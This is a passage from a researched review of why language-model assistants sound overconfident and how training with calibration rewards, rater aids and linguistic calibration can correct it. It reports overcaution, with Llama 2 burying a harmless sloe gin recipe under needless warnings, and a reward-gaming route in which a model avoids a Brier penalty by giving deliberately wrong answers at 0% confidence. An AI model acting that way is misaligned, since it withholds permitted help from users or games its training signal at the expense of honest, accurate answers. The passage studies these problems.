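Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of grading as a training signal. An automatic check gives a point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, so no rater is involved. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a raw language model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which made many of them hard to answer. After training, they asked the model for answers and confidence levels on HotpotQA and on six tests it had not trained on.

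| | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Six other tests, before | Six other tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Implied average confidence | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The last row adds the ECE to the accuracy, as in the earlier calculation for Llama 3. After training, the model's stated confidence was apparently 100% for nearly every answer, and it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration still improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other tests accuracy hardly changed, so calibration got worse.

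The rise of about seven points in stated confidence is larger than the 1.1 points that ordinary preference training added in Leng and colleagues' experiment, although the models and tests differed. The model also stated about 93% confidence before this training, when it had had no preference training.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar rise when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, went from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of the ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The competition has only 30 problems, though the model answered each one eight times.

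A simple case shows why such rewards sharpen a model's probabilities. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model gives answer A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to choose A every time, with an internal probability of 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. Training it to imitate the right answers instead minimizes the average of −log P, which here is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is lowest when q is 0.6, so the internal probability matches how often A is right.

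*Know When You're Wrong* explains the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning along these lines. It argues that DPO also sharpens probabilities, because it widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers without requiring the probabilities to match how often answers are right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that maximizing reward can leave much of the probability on a single output. Ma and colleagues state that every optimal model puts all its probability on one response. That is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns just as much reward. If a question has only one right answer, though, those responses all give that answer.

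This reasoning applies to internal probabilities and doesn't explain why stated confidence should rise. A reward of one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one is the same whatever confidence the model states. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still found that this reward tended to produce the most overconfident models when compared with seven rewards that did take confidence into account. The reward may have left earlier overconfidence in place. Or responses with high stated confidence may have been right more often, so rewarding right answers also reinforced the high numbers. The second explanation can't account for the result of Damani and colleagues, who didn't ask for confidence during this training.

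The training algorithm can matter as well as the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is commonly used for this kind of training, generates several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identifies this division as the cause of severe overconfidence in models trained to predict the probability of uncertain events. With the same reward, PPO and another algorithm without the division produced well-calibrated models. But the division can't be the only cause, because Tan and colleagues left it out and still found overconfidence.

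Some kinds of confidence remain useful after training with correctness rewards, such as the model's internal confidence after reasoning in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. The researchers had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% when they counted only the most confident tenth of its solutions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that a correctness reward doesn't produce calibration, which needs separate training.

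If checked answers are the cause, overconfidence should grow in training stages without raters. It did in the raw Qwen model and in the last stage of Tülu 3. However, these studies measured probabilities and stated numbers, not hedges in ordinary conversation.

### Imitating people who knew the answer

Assistants also learn their tone from text that people wrote. Someone who publishes an answer, or writes an example for instruction tuning, usually knows the answer or has looked it up. People who don't know are more likely to write nothing. Suppose writers are unsure of 5% of their answers and hedge exactly those, but a model trained on the answers has learned only 60% of them and guesses the rest. If the model copies the writers' rate of hedging, it will hedge 5% of its answers even though 40% are guesses.

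Kalai and colleagues prove a related result about models trained only to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing in the rest of the text reveals a birthday that appears only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Including "I don't know" in the text does not remove the problem, but later training can. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes this research, stresses that such errors aren't inevitable because a model can abstain.

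Training a model to imitate text can give it well-calibrated probabilities but overconfident wording. If a model gives Port Vila a probability of 60% and Luganville 40%, it may write "It's Port Vila" six times out of ten and "It's Luganville" the other four, with no hedge in either answer.

There is little direct evidence on how much of an assistant's tone comes from imitation. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites a finding that distilled models, which learn from another model's written reasoning, use hesitation words such as "wait" far more often than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that models copy verbal habits from examples, but here the examples added hesitation. The words also appear in a model's reasoning, so they are weak evidence about hedges in its final answers.

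Better examples can improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on correct examples lowered its average expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. But the training also included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, and ordinary example answers don't teach a model to judge that.

The chat format may trigger a style of speaking that the model learned from example conversations. *The Alignment Paradox* reports how many of 22,267 factual questions each model gave a wrong answer to with an internal probability of at least 95%.

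| Model family | Raw model | Finished model, without chat format | Finished model, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The paper concludes that changes to the models' weights, not the chat format, account for most of the increase. Its counts support this only for Mistral, and only narrowly. Without the chat format, about two-thirds of the increase disappeared for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3. The models may have learned from example answers to be surer in this format, but preference training normally uses the format too, so the counts can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

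If imitation is the main cause, a model should already sound sure after instruction tuning, before any training on preference data. Leng and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model at that stage, and its stated confidence was already much too high, which fits this explanation. The wording of the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested fits less well, because it still used hedges more often than strengtheners.

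### Developers' choices of style

Developers can also decide directly how an assistant should sound. They can write hidden instructions, tell the people who write example answers what tone to use, or penalize hedges in the reward, as ClaimDiff-RL does once hedging exceeds a fixed allowance. In the hidden-instruction experiment, a single sentence changed how assertive the answers were.

Published guidance can leave unclear how sure an assistant should be before it answers. According to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it doesn't say how much worse a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero. Penalties of 0.01 points and nine points for a wrong answer both fit the ranking, but the first makes a guess worthwhile if it has more than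 about a 1% chance of being right, while the second requires more than a 90% chance.

The same paper's scores suggest that developers have made different choices about abstaining. When the question said nothing about scoring, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%. These figures follow from the published scores with and without a penalty. The developers face much the same benchmarks, so right-or-wrong grading alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Knowledge explains some of them, since Gemini answered 71% of the questions correctly and so had fewer to abstain on. Abstaining lowered Claude's accuracy, the usual measure, which rose from 37% to 46% when the models were instructed to always guess.

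A developer could measure the effect of a style instruction by removing it and asking the same model the same questions. The model's training would be unchanged, so the preference data couldn't have caused any difference in tone. Outsiders may be unable to run this test on a commercial assistant because they can't always see or remove its instructions.

### When assistants are too cautious

Some assistants sound too cautious rather than too sure. Llama 2 answered a question about sloe gin with warnings instead of a recipe, mentioning harmful or toxic ingredients and advising against making the drink without proper knowledge and equipment. In the extracts that Hosking and colleagues published, the model began listing the ingredients when told to sound authoritative, so ignorance doesn't explain its first answer. The authoritative version still recommended consulting a medical professional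 before drinking alcohol.

Safety training can produce this kind of answer because it rewards caution according to the risk of harm. Suppose a developer treats a harmful answer as 50 times as bad as a needless warning, and a warning would prevent the harm. The assistant then scores better by adding a warning whenever the chance of harm is above 2%, whether or not it knows the recipe. A model that learns caution from requests about drugs or explosives may also apply it to harmless requests that resemble them, such as one about making a drink at home.

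Such warnings don't help a reader judge which facts might be wrong. An assistant can surround a recipe with warnings and still confidently state the wrong quantity of sugar. Researchers could help separate the two kinds of caution by testing assistants on easy questions about risky subjects and obscure questions about harmless ones. Safety training should add warnings mainly to answers about the risky subjects, while an assistant that hedges according to its knowledge should hedge mainly on the obscure questions.

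Llama 2's answer is also evidence against the idea that preference training simply gives raters what they like. The raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues penalized refusals more than any other error, so a model trained only to please them should have given the recipe. Safety training probably outweighed that preference. But this is one example, and the models in the experiment seldom refused requests that had no style instruction.

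### Do the causes add up?

These causes can add up because they affect the same model at different stages of training. A model can learn a confident manner from its training examples, lose some hedges in preference training, and become even more confident when a correctness check rewards its guesses. The causes can also reinforce each other. If an AI judge does the checking and rejects hedged answers, a reward meant to measure only correctness also penalizes hedging.

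But stated confidence can already exceed 90% before preference training, which leaves only a few points for all the causes combined to add. Correcting the raters' bias alone might therefore make little difference, because training that rewards only correctness could push the numbers back up. When confidence is stated as a number, these other causes leave rater bias a small role in ordinary preference training. The exception is training that asks for a confidence score and has a biased reward model judge it, as in one of the conditions Leng and colleagues tested.

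Rater bias can affect wording more easily. A correctness check normally gives "It's Port Vila" and "I think it's Port Vila" the same reward, and imitation should keep hedges about as common as they were in the examples. A reward model that has learned to penalise hedges would favour the plain statement. If hedged answers became rarer during preference training while instructions and safety rules stayed the same, the most likely cause would be the preferences of raters or AI judges. The closest published observation is the shift towards strengtheners in the GPT-3 family, but it did not come from a controlled comparison.

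A direct test could extend the earlier idea by training four copies of one model, two on preference data that includes the raters' taste for assertive answers and two on data without it. One copy from each pair would then train on automatically checked answers. Comparing the four copies' hedges, stated confidence and accuracy would show how much the raters' taste and the training on checked answers each contribute, and whether their effects add together.

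## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Raters judge facts more accurately when they can see relevant evidence, and training with some rewards brings a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy. But these rewards usually train the model to state its confidence as a number, which doesn't directly change how sure an ordinary answer sounds. Linguistic calibration does change the wording of answers, and it helped readers judge how much to believe without making the answers less accurate. There is little evidence on whether users like the results.

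### Helping raters check facts

In Wu and Aji's experiment, raters with advanced degrees were much better than crowdworkers at choosing correct answers over badly flawed ones, but such raters are scarcer and usually cost more.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether AI could help ordinary raters instead. They asked people on Prolific whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

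The table shows how often each method matched the verdicts of a separate group of high-quality raters. The "doubtful" sentences are the 280 where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of several raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI fact-checker, with raters deciding the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
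| The same, with raters seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People could improve on an AI fact-checker that was more accurate overall because they did better on the doubtful sentences. The majority of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using human raters only for the doubtful sentences, which were 15% of the total, also saves money. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on the sentences they tested, so accuracy on new ones might be slightly lower.

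Raters' accuracy depended on how much of the AI fact-checker's output they saw. When its verdict on a doubtful sentence was right, showing raters only its search results and quotations raised their individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong.

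In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals reached 82.7% accuracy, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to practice, but the raters also worked more slowly, judging about 13 sentences an hour in the later experiments, compared with 25 in the first. The slower figure includes raters who had AI output to read, but extra time may still explain part of the improvement. If so, the higher accuracy took nearly twice as much rater time.

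The study shows that raters can catch more errors. It did not vary tone or train a model on the ratings, so it does not show that an assistant trained on their judgements would sound less sure.

The raters in this study judged only accuracy, which is one way to keep style from affecting the ratings, but a separate accuracy rating is not enough to remove the effect of tone. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, people who marked errors without giving quality scores still marked fewer errors in authoritative answers. A separate rating does let a developer decide how much accuracy should count, instead of leaving each rater to weigh it against style. However, a right answer may get the same score with or without a hedge, so the developer would still need a rule for hedges.

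### Letting raters say they are unsure

Raters who have to choose between two answers may go by tone when they don't know which is right. An "unsure" option could keep some of those choices out of the preference data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 raters are comparing two answers about the capital of Vanuatu, "I'm not sure, maybe it's Port Vila" and "I'm certain it's Luganville." Forty know it's Port Vila and choose the first answer. Of the other 60, 45 choose the second for its tone and 15 choose the first, so the right answer gets 55% of the votes. If two-thirds of the uninformed raters in each group chose "unsure" instead, the right answer would get 45 of the remaining 60 votes, or 75%.

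Letting raters say they can't judge an answer works only if they notice that they don't know, and the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing an AI answer makes that harder. Jain and colleagues offered a "Can't confidently assess" option, but they asked raters to avoid it and counted it as a wrong verdict, so their results don't show whether the option would improve preference data.

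Opinion surveys provide some support, since adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. They argue that many ratings may not reflect a genuine preference, and recommend checking this by giving raters the same item twice, rewording it or changing the order of the answers. Developers could then drop ratings that fail these checks or give them less weight.

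PRISM contains 44 cases where the same person scored an identical exchange differently by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored an exchange of "Hello" and a polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

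These results show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. A rater can be perfectly consistent without judging well, for example by giving every request a score of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their checks could miss a preference for confident answers, because a rater who marks down every hedge can pass them all. To detect that preference, a developer would need a controlled comparison of wordings, like the one proposed earlier.

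### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can try to correct for a known bias, as BA-DPO does during training and Arena does for length and formatting in its rankings. But correcting for a preference for confidence does not teach a model how confident to be, which requires a reward that depends on how well the model's confidence matches the correctness of its answers.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, does this with a penalty. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the penalty is the squared difference between stated confidence c and the outcome. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

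p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If a model's answer, "Port Vila", has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60%, 0.33 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

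The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain difference, the expected penalty for the same answer would be 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at 100% confidence. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest confidence gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other confidence does as well.

A proper scoring rule can still make a model's answers worse. If a model's stated confidence matches the probability p that its answer is right, the Brier penalty averages p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. The model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a false answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this with a method they call RLCR, which adds one point for a right answer. The expected reward then becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

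Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model with different rewards and found that the weight on the penalty matters. The middle columns of the table are calculated for a question where the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. The last column gives measured accuracy on the hard questions in a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Best guess, with 30% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, with 0% confidence | Accuracy after training |
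|---|---|---|---|
| One point if right | 0.30 | 0 | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | 0 | 0.0% |
| One point if right, minus the Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0 | 20.3% |
| One point if right, minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0 | 9.6% |

With the doubled penalty, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than the model's best guess whenever that guess has less than a 50% chance of being right. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence instead of guessing. That may be better for a reader than a wrong guess, but it also discards answers that would have been right.

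### What these rewards change

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with the correctness-only training described earlier, using the same model and questions. The third row shows how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

| | HotpotQA, correctness only | HotpotQA, RLCR | Six other tests, correctness only | Six other tests, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
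| ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Right answer got higher confidence | 50% | 69% | 50% | 68% |
| Average length in tokens | 92 | 249 | 142 | 300 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other tests, the error was less than half as large as with correctness training, but still substantial.

The responses are longer because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, the RLCR model used only 113 tokens on HotpotQA and its ECE rose to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

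Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic scoring rule. The reward is log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence as a probability. They limited c so that the reward stays finite. To keep the model from learning to give wrong answers, they let it answer first and then trained only its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10.

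On trivia questions, this reduced a Llama 3 model's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and left its accuracy at 63%. It also gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 86% of the time, up from 59%. In the same comparison, Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C methods, which don't use known answers, produced ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361.

The improvement carried over unevenly to subjects outside the training questions. On medical questions, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, it stayed close to 0.29, although the model's score for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones rose from 54% to 64%.

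Both methods need computing time and questions with known answers. Each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one graphics processor. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a reward model could assess correctness where no answer key exists, but they didn't test this, and a judge that rejects hedged answers could bring the bias back. Both evaluations measured accuracy and calibration, not whether users preferred the trained models. The methods train a model to state its confidence as a number, so it could learn to give 40% when asked and still write "It's Luganville" without hedging in an ordinary answer.

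### Why confidence still clusters at high values

A model may also keep stating only a few confidence values after training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, even though many responses were wrong. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR reduced its ECE, but its confidence still clustered on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

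The explanation is that a model in reinforcement learning gets feedback only on the confidence values it tries. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards a value is

probability of stating it × (its expected reward − average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 99 of 100 tries and 40% in the other. With the Brier penalty, the push towards 40% is 0.01 × (−0.24 + 0.4875), or about 0.0025. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.0625, about 25 times as strong. Stating 40% earns a higher expected reward in both cases, but the first model rarely does it and so learns it slowly.

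Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT, to teach the model to use the whole scale. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which was 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses were correct, the correct ones got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then trained the model on equal numbers of responses at each target value, but had it imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

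With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics tests and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight non-mathematics tests. Accuracy rose by almost two points on both sets. CalibSFT also helped when the model described its confidence as low, medium or high instead of giving a number. The method requires extra sampling and another round of training, and it still needs questions with known answers.

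RLCR is still useful despite the clustering. The researchers write that it failed to improve the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones during training, but in their final results on the mathematics tests, the RLCR model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 82% of the time, compared with 72% for the original model.

### Training answers for their readers

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model to write calibrated prose. They define a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make well-calibrated forecasts from it. Of the answers readers judge 60% likely after reading the text, about 60% should be right.

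In the first of two training stages, the model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request, and another language model merges them into a summary. The summary uses confident wording for claims that appear in most of the paragraphs, and doubtful wording or a low percentage for rare ones. The original model then learns to write such summaries directly.

The second stage rewards the model for leading a reader to accurate conclusions. The reader sees a paragraph and a related question, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If a paragraph leads the reader to give the correct answer, Port Vila, a 60% chance, the reward is log 0.6, or −0.51. If the paragraph confidently names Luganville and the reader gives Port Vila a 1% chance, the reward is −4.6. Using human readers would be slow and expensive, so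 the researchers trained a model to imitate one. Training needs questions with known answers, but no human raters.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" tested linguistic calibration on Llama 2 7B and compared the result with the same base model trained only for factual accuracy. On trivia questions, both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the linguistically calibrated text, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement also held for scientific and biomedical questions.

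Without further training, the model also wrote better calibrated biographies, and more of its claims were correct. Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy to less precise claims. For example, a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne states with certainty that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, a claim so vague that it is hard to get wrong. It gives a 75% chance that he worked as a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so the reader can see that the birthplace is uncertain but can't learn the right one from the biography.

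Many of the model's statements of confidence are percentages, which are easier to interpret than "maybe". The researchers also told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results don't show how an informed reader would use the text.

Later methods aim for more natural wording. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training examples in which another language model adds a hedge to each sentence without otherwise changing its claim. The hedge matches the confidence of the model being trained, so a model that is wrongly sure of Luganville would still sound sure. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model trained this way still expressed the wrong degree of confidence when its internal confidence was low, and that the paper's own method corrected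 this. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that instead rewrites answers after the model has produced them. *LoVeC* (2025) also covers long answers, but attaches a confidence score to each sentence.

Band and colleagues measured readers' forecasts but not whether readers liked the text, so we have to estimate the loss in approval from other data. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues analyzed, a hedged text beat a plain one about 45.5% of the time. If the hedge caused that whole disadvantage, an assistant that hedged 30% of its answers would win 48.7% of comparisons with an otherwise identical assistant that never hedged. With the stronger penalty that Arena voters gave noncommittal answers, it would win about 47%.

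Those losses are small, but a developer who chose between versions only by raters' votes would still reject the calibrated one. Preference training after calibration could also remove the hedges if the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores.
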